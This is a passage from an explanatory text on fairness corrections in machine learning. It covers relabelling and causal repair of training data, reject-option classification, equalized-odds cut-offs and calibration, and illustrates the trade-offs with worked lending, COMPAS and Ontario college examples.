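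Without the limit on distortion, the method could replace everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole file. The file as a whole would look the same and the groups would have equal rates, but a careful borrower might receive the record of someone who had defaulted three times.

For the COMPAS records, Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for moving someone to the next category of age or number of past crimes, and 2 for changing "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". They set a penalty of 10,000 for larger jumps and for changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", which effectively forbids these changes. They chose these values by judgement, for demonstration.

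They report the effect on recorded outcomes in an earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017). The share recorded as reoffending changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The repair has to relabel about 32% of the African-American men who reoffended to get these figures. At 2 points each, the average penalty is 0.64, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, so one of the paper's reported settings seems to be wrong.

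The repair also moved some men under 25 into the 25-to-45 category, and the recorded reoffending rate rose among middle-aged white men with one to three past crimes. With a stricter distortion limit of 0.25, Calmon and colleagues found no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. The permitted changes may therefore be too small to achieve the equality a user wants.

In the published version, Calmon and colleagues trained standard models on the repaired data. Discrimination fell close to the targets of 0.05 and 0.1, but the models lost some accuracy. On COMPAS the loss was larger than with a competing method that replaces the attributes with newly learned ones, which they attribute partly to their limits on distortion. Their method must also alter each new person's record before the model scores it, which requires knowing that person's group, and two people with identical records may receive different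 values.

### Remove only the forbidden influences

All these repairs aim for equal rates overall, even if a legitimate factor explains part of the gap. In *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), the user chooses which attributes group membership is allowed to influence the outcome through. For admissions like Berkeley's, a user might allow sex to influence admission through choice of department. Sex may also affect an applicant's hobbies, and if the admissions office favours certain hobbies, the user would probably not allow that influence.

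The repair then changes the training data so that, among people with the same permitted attributes, the label is statistically unrelated to the protected attribute and to every forbidden one. Salimi and colleagues prove that a model that closely matches such data is fair by their definition, and the user doesn't need to supply a full diagram of what causes what.

Their system adds and removes as few whole records as possible. Suppose the file records only group, income and the decision, and the user allows income to influence the decision. Approval rates should then match between groups within each income band. In one band, 6 of 8 people from group A were approved, but only 3 of 6 from group B. Removing two of group B's refusals raises its approval rate to 3 out of 4, which matches group A's 75%. No single addition or removal would equalize the rates.

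If the file in the full lending example recorded only group and decision, the smallest repair would be to delete about 133 of group B's 240 refusals, which would raise its approval rate to 60%. If the file also contained forbidden attributes, the repair would have to break their link with the decision too. Repair size is measured here by the number of records added or removed. Changing a label removes one record and adds another, so the 80 promotions described earlier would count as 160 changes.

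Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Salimi and colleagues turn the problem into a set of logical conditions. The compulsory ones ensure that the repaired data meet the fairness condition. Each of the others is met by keeping an existing record or leaving out a new one, and a standard solver satisfies as many of these as it can. This took 30 to 40 seconds on the census data, which has about 48,000 rows. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice, and that solvers for one major class of them have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

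On the census data, Salimi and colleagues permitted education, occupation, age and working hours but not marital status. The income column gives household income for married people, and more of the men than the women are married, so marital status gives men a spurious advantage. A partial repair removed almost half of the measured bias and lowered accuracy by 1%. Full repairs reduced bias about as much as deleting sex and marital status did, with much higher accuracy.

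They also compared Capuchin with Calmon's method and Feldman's value repair. On COMPAS, both methods evened out the overall rates but made the model treat people with the same criminal history differently by race, this time disadvantaging white defendants, although the effect was not always statistically significant. The comparison gives Capuchin an advantage, because the other two methods are meant to repair new records as well, but here they repaired only the training data.

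Causal repair depends heavily on which attributes the file contains. In another example from Salimi and colleagues, two departments admit every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of the men and half of the women are qualified. Half of the women apply to each department, and 80% of those who apply to department A are qualified. Only a tenth of the men apply to A, and all of them are qualified. Department A therefore admits 100% of men and 80% of women, and department B admits 44% of men and 20% of women, although sex has no effect on any decision. The repair changes nothing if the file records qualifications and the user permits their use, but if the file omits them, the repair will remove a difference that prejudice did not cause. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) extends the approach to files with missing attributes.

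### Change fewer labels, or add synthetic records

Some newer methods stop before the groups' rates are equal. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) treats biased labels as errors in the data. It first changes the labels that conflict most strongly with a model's predictions, and stops when it reaches a maximum share of changed labels, when the remaining conflicts are too weak, or when the groups are close enough. *GFLC* (2025) lets the user set a tolerance around the overall approval rate. With a tolerance of 10%, the approval rates of the lender's groups would have to be between 46.8% and 57.2%. That would take 28 promotions in group B and 17 demotions in group A, less than half of the 96 changes needed for equality. The ratio of approval rates would then be 82%, which passes the 80% rule.

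*TABFAIRGDT* (2025) uses decision trees to generate entirely new data that meet a fairness requirement, instead of adjusting the existing records. A lender could also keep every real record and add synthetic ones. Adding 200 synthetic approved applicants to group B would give both groups 360 approvals out of 600. But more than half of group B's approvals would be synthetic, and a generator trained on only 160 real approvals would reproduce any peculiarities in them.

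*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) studies how many synthetic records to add for each combination of group and label when the aim is equal opportunity. According to the paper, balancing the combinations exactly may not reduce the disparity most, especially if the model must stay accurate, and differences between synthetic and real people can introduce bias. A lender should therefore try several amounts and compare the results on real applicants.

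### Does repair falsify the records?

One objection to relabelling is that it makes the file untrue, since the repaired file lists these 48 people as approved when the lender refused them. Kamiran and Calders themselves call the method "rather intrusive". The usual reply is that the labels were already distorted. A lender trains on past decisions because it treats them as a guide to who deserves a loan, and if its officers were prejudiced, some of those labels were wrong to begin with. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a teaching text, likewise presents relabelling as an attempt to reduce historical bias.

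The reply is right when the labels are human judgements and there is good reason to think they were biased. Even then, it supports changing some of a group's labels but gives no way to tell which ones are wrong. In the lending example, 60 of the 240 people refused in group B were qualified. With a very good ranking, all 48 people promoted could be qualified, but a random choice would include only about 12 qualified people. The demotions are harder to defend because the lender approved only 24 unqualified people in group A, so at least 24 of the 48 demotions would mark a qualified person as refused.

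The objection is right when the labels record facts. Suppose the lender knew whether each of the 1,000 applicants would repay, used that as the label, and found rates of 70% and 50%. The gap would again be 20 points and the formula would again call for 48 changes in each group, but all 96 changed labels would be false. Kamiran and Calders describe a similar case, in which members of one ethnic group are a higher risk because they have less family money to fall back on if they lose their jobs. They accept that the labels are correct in this case and that accuracy against them is the right goal, although the bank still may not use ethnicity as a stand-in for family support.

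Many real gaps are a mixture of the two. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, criticise earlier methods for removing the whole gap even when another attribute, such as education, explains part of it. The objection applies to the explained part of such a gap, and the reply applies to the rest if bias caused it.

The reply also applies only to labels. A court's prejudice cannot have affected a defendant's age, so moving a 22-year-old into the 25-to-45 category corrects nothing. Reweighting leaves each person's record unchanged, but the weighted file still misstates how often the lender approved each group. Whichever method it uses, a lender should keep the original file because it will need the real decisions for any later audit.

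Changing training labels can also be a way to test a model's decisions, whether or not the new labels are true. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) changes a small number of training labels and checks whether the model's decision about a particular person would have been different. If reversing a few doubtful refusals from years ago would turn an applicant's refusal into an approval, the lender has good reason to review that application by hand.

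## Modify the outputs to balance results between groups

Output modification adjusts a model's scores or decisions without changing the model. Unlike correcting the training data, it doesn't require retraining, so a lender can use it on scores bought from another company, whose model the lender usually can't retrain. Most of these methods require knowing each applicant's group, and some also require records of who repaid.

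### Reverse the borderline decisions

Reject-option classification, which Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang introduced in 2012, changes only the model's least certain decisions. The lender chooses a band around a probability of 0.5. It approves everyone in the protected group who falls inside the band, refuses everyone in the comparison group who does, and follows the model for everyone else.

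Here are ten applicants, with the model's estimate of the chance that each will repay and a band from 0.4 to 0.6:

| Group | Probability | Model's decision | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| A | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |
| A | 0.55 | Approve | Refuse |
| A | 0.45 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A | 0.20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| B | 0.65 | Approve | Approve |
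| B | 0.48 | Refuse | Approve |
| B | 0.30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| B | 0.15 | Refuse | Refuse |

The model approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The correction swaps these rates, so the band is too wide. A band from 0.46 to 0.54 would change only the decision at 0.48, and both groups would have a 60% approval rate. The lender therefore has to try several widths on past data.

Reversing a borderline decision adds little to the expected number of errors. Refusing the applicant at 0.48 is a mistake with probability 0.48 and approving them is a mistake with probability 0.52, so changing the refusal to an approval adds 0.04 expected errors. Approving the applicant at 0.15 would add 0.70.

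Another argument for the method is that bias mostly affects borderline cases. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a biased official first scores each applicant on merit, then adds a fixed amount for one group or subtracts it for the other. If the amount is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.5, the bias can change decisions only for people whose merit score is between 0.4 and 0.6. The argument fails if the bias was large, or if it also distorted the records from which the model learned to score merit.

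For lenders with several models, one version of the method treats an applicant as borderline when the models' predictions differ. Another version, added in the 2018 paper, also compares applicants with similar people to identify those who suffered discrimination. The paper then measures how much of a gap in approval rates has a legitimate explanation. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B apply for small loans, and the rest for large ones. The approval rates, averaged over the two groups, are 60% for small loans and 30% for large ones. The difference in what people applied for explains (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.6 + (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points, of the gap. If the whole gap is 20 points, a lender could choose a band that removes about 11, the unexplained part. Kamiran and colleagues report that their corrections tend to remove this part first.

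### Equalise true positive rates without scores

Some lenders receive only a yes or no for each applicant. They can't tell which cases were borderline, so they can only change some decisions at random. In the lending example, the program approves 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 70% in group B. The lender can make these rates equal in two simple ways.

The lender can approve one in three of the 240 applicants refused in group B. This adds 80 loans, 20 to qualified people and 60 to unqualified people, and raises group B's true positive rate to 0.80. Or it can withdraw one in eight of the 360 approvals in group A. This takes loans from 42 qualified and 3 unqualified people, and lowers group A's true positive rate to 0.70.

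| | Original decisions | Approve 1 in 3 refused in B | Withdraw 1 in 8 approved in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| True positive rate, B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qualified people refused | 144 | 124 | 186 |
| Unqualified people approved | 44 | 104 | 41 |
| Total errors | 188 | 228 | 227 |

Withdrawing approvals is levelling down, because it harms group A without helping group B. But it produces one fewer error, so software set to equalise the rates with as few errors as possible would do it. Its advantage grows if a bad loan costs the lender more than a missed good one, as it usually does. To avoid this result, a lender has to add a condition, such as not allowing any group's true positive rate to fall.

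### Equalized odds as overlapping regions

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to find the best way to meet both requirements. For a program that outputs only yes or no, the lender has four numbers to choose. Let a₁ be the chance of approving someone in group A whom the program approved, and a₀ the chance of approving someone in group A whom it refused. Let b₁ and b₀ be the same for group B. In the lending example, the true positive rates match if

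$$0.80\,a_1+0.20\,a_0 = 0.70\,b_1+0.30\,b_0,$$

and the false positive rates match if

$$0.133\,a_1+0.867\,a_0 = 0.10\,b_1+0.90\,b_0.$$

All four numbers must lie between 0 and 1. The expected loss from errors is also a weighted sum of these numbers, so choosing them is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

The solution is easier to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Refusing everyone puts a group at (0, 0), and approving everyone puts it at (1, 1). Following the program puts group A at (0.133, 0.80), and reversing all the program's decisions puts it at (0.867, 0.20). The lender can reach any point in the parallelogram with these four corners by mixing the four policies. Group B's parallelogram also has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), but its other two are at (0.10, 0.70)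 and (0.90, 0.30). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender must choose a point where the parallelograms overlap.

The best such point is the upper-left corner of the overlap, where the true positive rate is 0.706 and the false positive rate is 0.118. To get there, the lender withdraws 2 in 17 of group A's approvals (about 42 people) and approves 1 in 51 of group B's refused applicants (about 5 people). Total errors rise from 188 to 227. This corner is best for any lender that considers a bad loan between about half and ten times as costly as a missed good one. Nearly all of the equality comes from levelling down, since a qualified applicant's chance of a loan drops by more than 9 percentage points in group A and rises by less than 1 in group B.

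Additional groups make the problem harder, because the chosen point must lie in every group's region. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, instead reduce several protected attributes to a single yes or no before applying a correction. The lender might define the protected group as everyone who is a woman or belongs to a racial minority, or as only those who are both. They acknowledge that the first definition can't single out minority women, who may face a distinct form of discrimination, and that the second leaves out people who belong to only one of the groups.

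### Use scores to set separate cut-offs

Scores let the lender make these corrections with fewer errors because it no longer has to choose people at random. Only a quarter of the refused applicants in group B are qualified, so approving 20 qualified people by lottery takes 80 loans, 60 of them bad. Suppose half of the 40 refused applicants with the highest scores are qualified. Lowering group B's cut-off to approve those 40 also reaches 20 qualified people, but with only 20 bad loans, and total errors stay at 188.

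Better scores help less with levelling down. Lowering group A's true positive rate to 0.70 means refusing 42 more qualified people, whatever the method, and even perfect scores could prevent only the group's 24 bad loans, so errors would rise by at least 18. With good enough scores, software that minimises errors will therefore raise group B's rate instead of cutting group A's.

Reject-option classification already sets separate cut-offs, since a band from 0.4 to 0.6 has the same effect as requiring 0.6 from group A and 0.4 from group B. But the two cut-offs must be equally far from 0.5. If the lender can choose each cut-off freely, it can aim for a particular fairness measure.

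Each possible cut-off gives a group one pair of false and true positive rates. These pairs form the group's ROC curve, which rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For equal opportunity, the lender picks points at the same height (the same true positive rate) on the two curves, which takes one fixed cut-off per group and no random decisions. Equalized odds requires a single point that both groups can reach, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. In that case the lender gives at least one group two cut-offs, approves everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between. The best available point lies on whichever curve is lower, so every group gets predictions as poor as those for the group that is hardest to predict.

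Hardt and colleagues estimated what each policy would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means a default loses the lender about 4.6 times as much as a good loan earns.

| Policy | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
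| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cut-off. Requiring equal selection rates reversed this pattern. The profit figures depend on how the study defined default, which was falling at least 90 days behind on any account within about two years. At a common cut-off for mainstream loans, 18% of people defaulted by this definition, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. A real lender's losses would therefore be different, but the example shows how much more the stricter measures can cost.

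These corrections can only be as good as the scores they start from. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score's error rates are within 1 percentage point of the ideal score's at every cut-off, the corrected decisions have a loss at most about 2.8 points above the lowest possible under equalized odds (on a scale where the worst mistake has a loss of 100). But even the best decisions under equalized odds may be poor. Hardt and colleagues recommend collecting better data first, and modifying the outputs only when that is no longer possible.

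### The same figures can have different causes

A correction that uses only scores, outcomes and group membership can't take account of why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary situations. In the first, a score combines a person's financial record with the language they speak at home. Language has no effect on repayment, but it reveals a person's group, and the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds removes language from the score, which most people would consider fair.

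In the second, the score is income. Income determines the chance of repayment, and group membership matters only because one group earns more. Equalized odds now requires adjusting the score by group, so two people from different groups with the same income get different scores.

The two situations can produce the same joint distribution of scores, outcomes and groups. Any method that uses only these three must make the same correction in both, even though the correction removes a proxy in one and penalises people for their group in the other. The lender can tell them apart only if it knows what goes into the score, and it may not know this if the model comes from a vendor.

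### Equalise errors and keep the scores calibrated

A lender can set a separate cut-off for each group without changing the scores, but if the scores themselves must satisfy equalized odds, it has to give up calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proposes a compromise that keeps the scores calibrated and equalises only one kind of error. The method, known as calibrated equalized odds, replaces some people's scores with the average for their group.

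Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated, and that qualified applicants score 0.80 on average in group A and 0.75 in group B. The shortfalls from a perfect score of 1 are 0.20 and 0.25. If everyone in group A received the group's base rate of 0.70 as their score, the shortfall there would be 0.30. The lender can equalise the shortfalls by giving that score to a randomly chosen share of group A,

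$$\alpha=\frac{0.25-0.20}{0.30-0.20}=0.5.$$

The scores remain calibrated, because 70% of the people chosen at random will repay. But half of group A, including its most reliable borrowers, now have scores that don't depend on their applications, and nobody in group B is better off. The average score of unqualified applicants also rises from 0.47 to 0.58 in group A but stays at 0.25 in group B, so the gap in the other kind of error grows.

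If qualified applicants in group B averaged 0.70, the lender would have to give every member of group A the same score. If they averaged less than 0.70, the method would have no solution. Pleiss and colleagues met this limit with COMPAS, where equalising false positives would have required scores for one group that were worse than its base rate. On census data, the method equalised one kind of error between men and women but widened the gap in the other. It did little harm only on a small heart disease dataset, because the groups' error rates were already close.

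Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can do better if the original scores can't be improved and must stay calibrated. They conclude that it may be wiser to choose either calibration or equal error rates. But their proof concerns average scores, and a lender may care only about its final decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a single cut-off.

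For example, suppose a program approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. If the base rates are 0.70 in group A and 0.50 in group B, 90% of those it approves in group A will repay, as will 37% of those it refuses. In group B the figures are 80% and 20%. If the lender uses these percentages as scores, they are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone reproduces the program's decisions with equal error rates. But each group has only two possible scores, so the scores don't help the lender set interest rates or compare two approved applicants.

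### Give every group the same scores, or reorder the list

A lender that wants equal selection rates can adjust its scores so that every group has the same distribution. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define the best adjustment as the one that makes scores independent of group with the smallest average squared change. The method applies Feldman and colleagues' rank-based repair to the scores instead of the inputs, and weights each group's values by group size. Suppose group A makes up 60% of applicants and group B 40%. If the person a quarter of the way down each group's ranking scores 0.90 in group A and 0.70 in group B, both receive 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.82.

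Any single cut-off then selects the same share of each group. Because the decision depends on a single number, no combination of attributes can reintroduce the difference. Qualified people in group A are still disadvantaged.

Recruiters often work down a ranked list and stop after the first page, so the order matters more to candidates than any cut-off. Re-ranking sets a minimum share for the protected group (group B) that must be met at every point in the list, counting from the top. With a minimum of 40%, rounded down, the first three places must include at least one person from group B and the first five at least two. The software fills each place with the highest-scoring candidate left, or with the highest-scoring one left from group B if the minimum would otherwise be missed.

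Suppose the top candidates in group A score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and those in group B score 0.84 and 0.80. By score alone, group A takes the first five places. After re-ranking, the top five are 0.95 (A), 0.92 (A), 0.84 (B), 0.90 (A) and 0.80 (B). Candidates keep their order within each group, but two people from group A drop out of the top five. The AIF360 toolkit includes a re-ranking method, though Defrance and colleagues found that users have to work out its definition of fairness from example code.

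### When the lender does not know the group

Nearly all of these methods need each new applicant's group, which a lender may not have or be allowed to use. One alternative is to predict the group. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), a second model estimates the chance that an applicant belongs to each group, and the cut-off varies with the estimate. If the cut-offs were 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, someone with a 75% chance of belonging to group B might face a cut-off of 0.45. If the estimate depended on neighbourhood, a member of group A who lives in a mostly group B neighbourhood would benefit, and a member of group B who lives elsewhere would lose out.

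A lender that knows people's groups can always ignore them, so the best rule that uses groups is at least as accurate as the best rule that doesn't, at the same level of fairness. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) derives the best possible rule with and without group information and calls the difference the cost of group-blindness. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) notes that methods that infer missing groups typically assume the user knows which features reveal them. That may be unrealistic for a dataset with many features.

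Another approach uses group membership only once, to adjust the model. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) does this to a trained neural network, using past records that include people's groups. The paper compares its method with others that need each new person's group, so in a test on law school data the researchers had to give those methods predicted groups.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose something simpler for models that take the protected attribute as an input. The lender runs the model once as if the applicant were a man and once as if she were a woman, then averages the results. If the model gives 0.70 and 0.60, the applicant scores 0.65 whatever their sex, so the lender doesn't need to know it. The results for a logistic regression on the Adult Income data were:

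| Correction | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates (women − men) | Average gap in error rates (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | −18.7 points | −9.6 points |
| CAFP | 84.3% | −11.6 | +0.8 |
| Equalized odds | 81.9% | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Reject option | 78.4% | −4.6 | +10.5 |

The last column averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. CAFP nearly eliminated the gap in error rates with almost no loss of accuracy. Reject-option classification came closest to equal selection rates, but it reversed the gap in error rates, from 9.6 points in men's favour to 10.5 points in women's favour.

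CAFP had much less effect on other models. With a random forest, the gap in selection rates fell only from 19.3 to 18.4 points. The averaging cancels out the separate weight that a logistic regression gives to sex, but a forest can probably recover much of the same information from marital status and other proxies. Similarly, when Kamiran and Calders deleted the sex column before training a decision tree, the gap hardly changed. On COMPAS, CAFP reduced the gap by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model, but at least 13 points remained.

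Arévalo and Oliva also offer a certificate that, after averaging, the gap in error rates can't exceed half the average change in score when the protected attribute is switched. This is wrong when the model uses proxies. For the lender whose model relies on postcode and ignores race, the certificate would guarantee a gap of zero, but averaging leaves the model's decisions unchanged, so it still rejects qualified people from the same neighbourhoods.

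### How well cut-offs carry over to new applicants

Cut-offs that equalise results among a lender's past applicants may not do so among later ones. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the group cut-offs in Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, to data from eight areas including lending, health care and education. The correction reduced the gap in selection rates between a model's most and least favoured groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points.

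Small gaps are partly noise, and a correction fitted to noise in one sample can easily widen the gap in the next. The five failures among the large gaps seem more fixable, since each became an improvement when Narla either left out very small groups or set the cut-offs on records the model had not been trained on. A model usually separates good and bad risks better among the people it was trained on, so cut-offs chosen on those people can be wrong for everyone else. The counts are small, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data.

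Narla also noticed that identical runs gave different results. Fairlearn decides some cases at random, which equalized odds often requires, and it drew new random numbers on each run. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable. It also lets a lender reproduce a decision if an applicant challenges it, although the explanation may still be that the applicant was rejected at random.

Even well-chosen cut-offs can stop working as the mix of applicants changes. Narla suggests a monitor that adds up how far the gap in selection rates exceeds 11 points in each period and raises an alarm when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 15 points would trigger the alarm in the third period. The monitor has been tested only on simulated changes, and because it tracks selection rates, it would not detect a correction that keeps those rates equal while approving the wrong people.

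## Check whether a correction helped the people it was meant for

A lender can equalise true positive rates by levelling down, which means approving fewer creditworthy applicants from the group with the higher rate. To find out whom a correction helped, the lender has to look at more than the measure it set out to equalise.

### How to judge a correction

The lender should fit the correction on one set of past applications and measure its effect on another set that it hasn't used to train the model or choose cut-offs. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites a review of published fairness methods for image recognition, none of which had used held-out data to determine error rates. Image models can fit their training examples almost perfectly, so their errors on those examples reveal little about their errors on new images. The methods reduced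 inequality, but probably because the models had become worse overall.

The results should show how many qualified people were refused and how many unqualified people were approved in each group, before and after the correction. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, which doesn't show who gained and who lost. The lender also needs these counts for groups that the correction did not target, and for combinations such as older women. Galhotra and colleagues found that a model trained to be fair on race still discriminated heavily by gender.

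If a correction changes the number of loans, the lender should compare it with the uncorrected system expanded or reduced to the same number. Approving one in three of the people refused in group B raises the total from 520 loans to 600 and reaches 20 more qualified people in that group. If the lender had instead spread the 80 extra loans at random over everyone it had refused, 40 would have gone to each group, reaching 10 qualified people in group B and 14 in group A. Half of group B's gain therefore comes from the increase in lending, and 14 fewer qualified people in group A get loans than under the random allocation.

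### Data repair against output modification

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared corrections by training 1,000 models on each of 11 tasks. Ten of the tasks used five datasets from a US census survey, covering income, commuting time, health insurance, moving house and employment. Each dataset was used for one task with four racial groups and another with two. The eleventh task used a dataset on the use of medical services. For each task, they tested 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method, with 50 random settings each. The fairness methods included two kinds of data repair and three that build the fairness requirement into training.

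Such methods are hard to compare when one gives higher accuracy and the other a smaller gap in error rates between groups. Suppose model X is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap, and model Y, trained to be fair, is 80% accurate with a 5-point gap. Cruz and Hardt propose resetting Y's cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy alone, which they call unprocessing. If Y then reaches only 81%, X has the better underlying scores, and Y should be compared with a version of X whose cut-offs also leave a 5-point gap.

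That second step requires a method that can target a gap of a chosen size. In earlier comparisons, output modification usually had to close the gap completely, while competing methods only had to reduce it. Cruz and Hardt extended the linear programme for equalized odds so that it finds the most accurate cut-offs for any permitted gap in true or false positive rates. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 points also meant that no cases had to be decided at random.

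They then picked the model with the most accurate scores for each task, ignoring fairness, and adjusted only its cut-offs. On data held back for testing, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The two data repair methods did poorly by comparison. One, which replaces people's attributes with newly learned ones, could make error rates nearly equal but lost a lot of accuracy.

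On two of the five census tasks with four groups, however, the model with the most accurate scores had been trained on repaired data. The repair had apparently improved the scores, and the cut-offs then equalised the errors.

The study tested many models, but its result has limited scope. Cruz and Hardt tested only methods with ready-made software, so they left out most of the repairs and label corrections described earlier. They judged every method by equal error rates, whereas many repairs aim for equal selection rates. All their data were tables like those a lender keeps, and standard methods probably produce close to the best possible scores on such data. This may not be true of images or text, and researchers have constructed artificial cases in which adjusting cut-offs is not the best approach. To use separate cut-offs, a lender must also know each applicant's group when it makes the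 decision, which is unnecessary if it corrects only its training labels or weights.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

A college that buys software to identify students at risk of dropping out usually can't retrain it or choose a better model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test what such a college can achieve by adjusting the software's outputs. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as if they had no access to it. They can't confirm that its predictions match the vendor's, so their exact figures may not apply to the real system.

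The model predicts whether a student will finish their programme on time, and advisors contact those it flags as unlikely to. It can miss a student who needs help, or flag one who would have finished anyway. The researchers applied six corrections to the predictions for 42,138 students in the test data. Multiplying their published rates by the group sizes gives approximate error counts for three of the corrections, all applied to domestic and international students:

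| | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Wrongly flagged, domestic | Wrongly flagged, international | All students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3,650 | 1,550 | 1,270 | 280 | 7,400 |
| Reject option | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,880 | 250 | 8,400 |
| Bias mitigation | 3,650 | 2,130 | 1,270 | 150 | 6,700 |
| Equal prediction rates | 1,370 | 240 | 5,960 | 7,500 | 22,900 |

The second correction, bias mitigation, uses a stand-in model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and replaces predictions that seem biased. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all from "at risk" to "likely to finish". About 130 of these changes removed an unnecessary flag from a student who would finish. The other 575 or so students would not finish, and the correction took them off the advisors' list.

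The model already gave 92% of international students the favourable prediction, compared with 76% of domestic students. The correction raised the international students' rate to 96% because the researchers' implementation treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. Their version of reject-option classification had the same flaw. Neither published method requires this, and a college could avoid the problem with reject-option classification by specifying the disadvantaged group itself. When McConvey and colleagues set it to favour the group with the lower rate of favourable predictions, the gap in those rates shrank from 16.1 points to 8.6, although the model then missed about 500 more domestic students. The bias mitigation method changed nothing when they set it to do the same.

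Calling international students advantaged also hides a difference within the group. A favourable prediction is good for a student who will finish but bad for one who needs help. The uncorrected model already missed 56% of the international students who did not finish, compared with 44% of the domestic ones. Bias mitigation raised the international rate to 77%, so it harmed the international students whom an early warning system is meant to find.

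The last row of the table comes from giving each group its own cut-off so that about half its members are predicted to finish. This would flag 54% of all students, but advisors can handle perhaps 8% to 25%. The researchers chose the target of one half. They could instead have used 82% in both groups, the share of all students the uncorrected model predicted would finish, which would have equalised the rates without adding to the caseload. Much of the damage in that row therefore comes from flagging more students, and only a comparison that flags the same number could isolate the effect of equalising the rates.

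A correction for gender cut the difference between women's and men's true positive rates from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The number of students wrongly predicted to succeed rose from about 5,200 to 8,600. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on the college's dashboard converge while students are no better off, or are worse off.

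The results for small groups were too uncertain to conclude much from. The test data included 42 students whose gender was unknown, of whom 18 had finished. The uncorrected model correctly identified 12 of the 18, a true positive rate of 67%, but the confidence interval was 43% to 88%.

### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

Cruz and Hardt found the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates, and McConvey and colleagues found that several other corrections did little or made things worse. The six corrections McConvey and colleagues tested did not include the method that did best in Cruz and Hardt's larger comparison. The most similar one set a separate cut-off for each group, but it equalised predictions rather than errors. The college had the scores, groups and past outcomes that Cruz and Hardt's method requires, so it might have done better with that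 method, though the quality of the vendor's scores would still have limited the results.

The larger study also reduces each model to two numbers, its accuracy and its largest gap in error rates. A model can offer the best possible trade-off between those numbers and still reach equality by levelling down. Cruz and Hardt say that their work does not address whether error rates should be equal. Their method is a good way to equalize error rates once a lender has chosen that goal, but the lender still has to count the errors in each group to find out which groups ended up worse off.

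### The objection to levelling down

To illustrate the problem, Mittelstadt and colleagues describe software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can lower the cut-off for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become too many to accept, and a gap remains. The hospital could close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for white patients, but this would miss more of their cancers without finding any more in Black patients.

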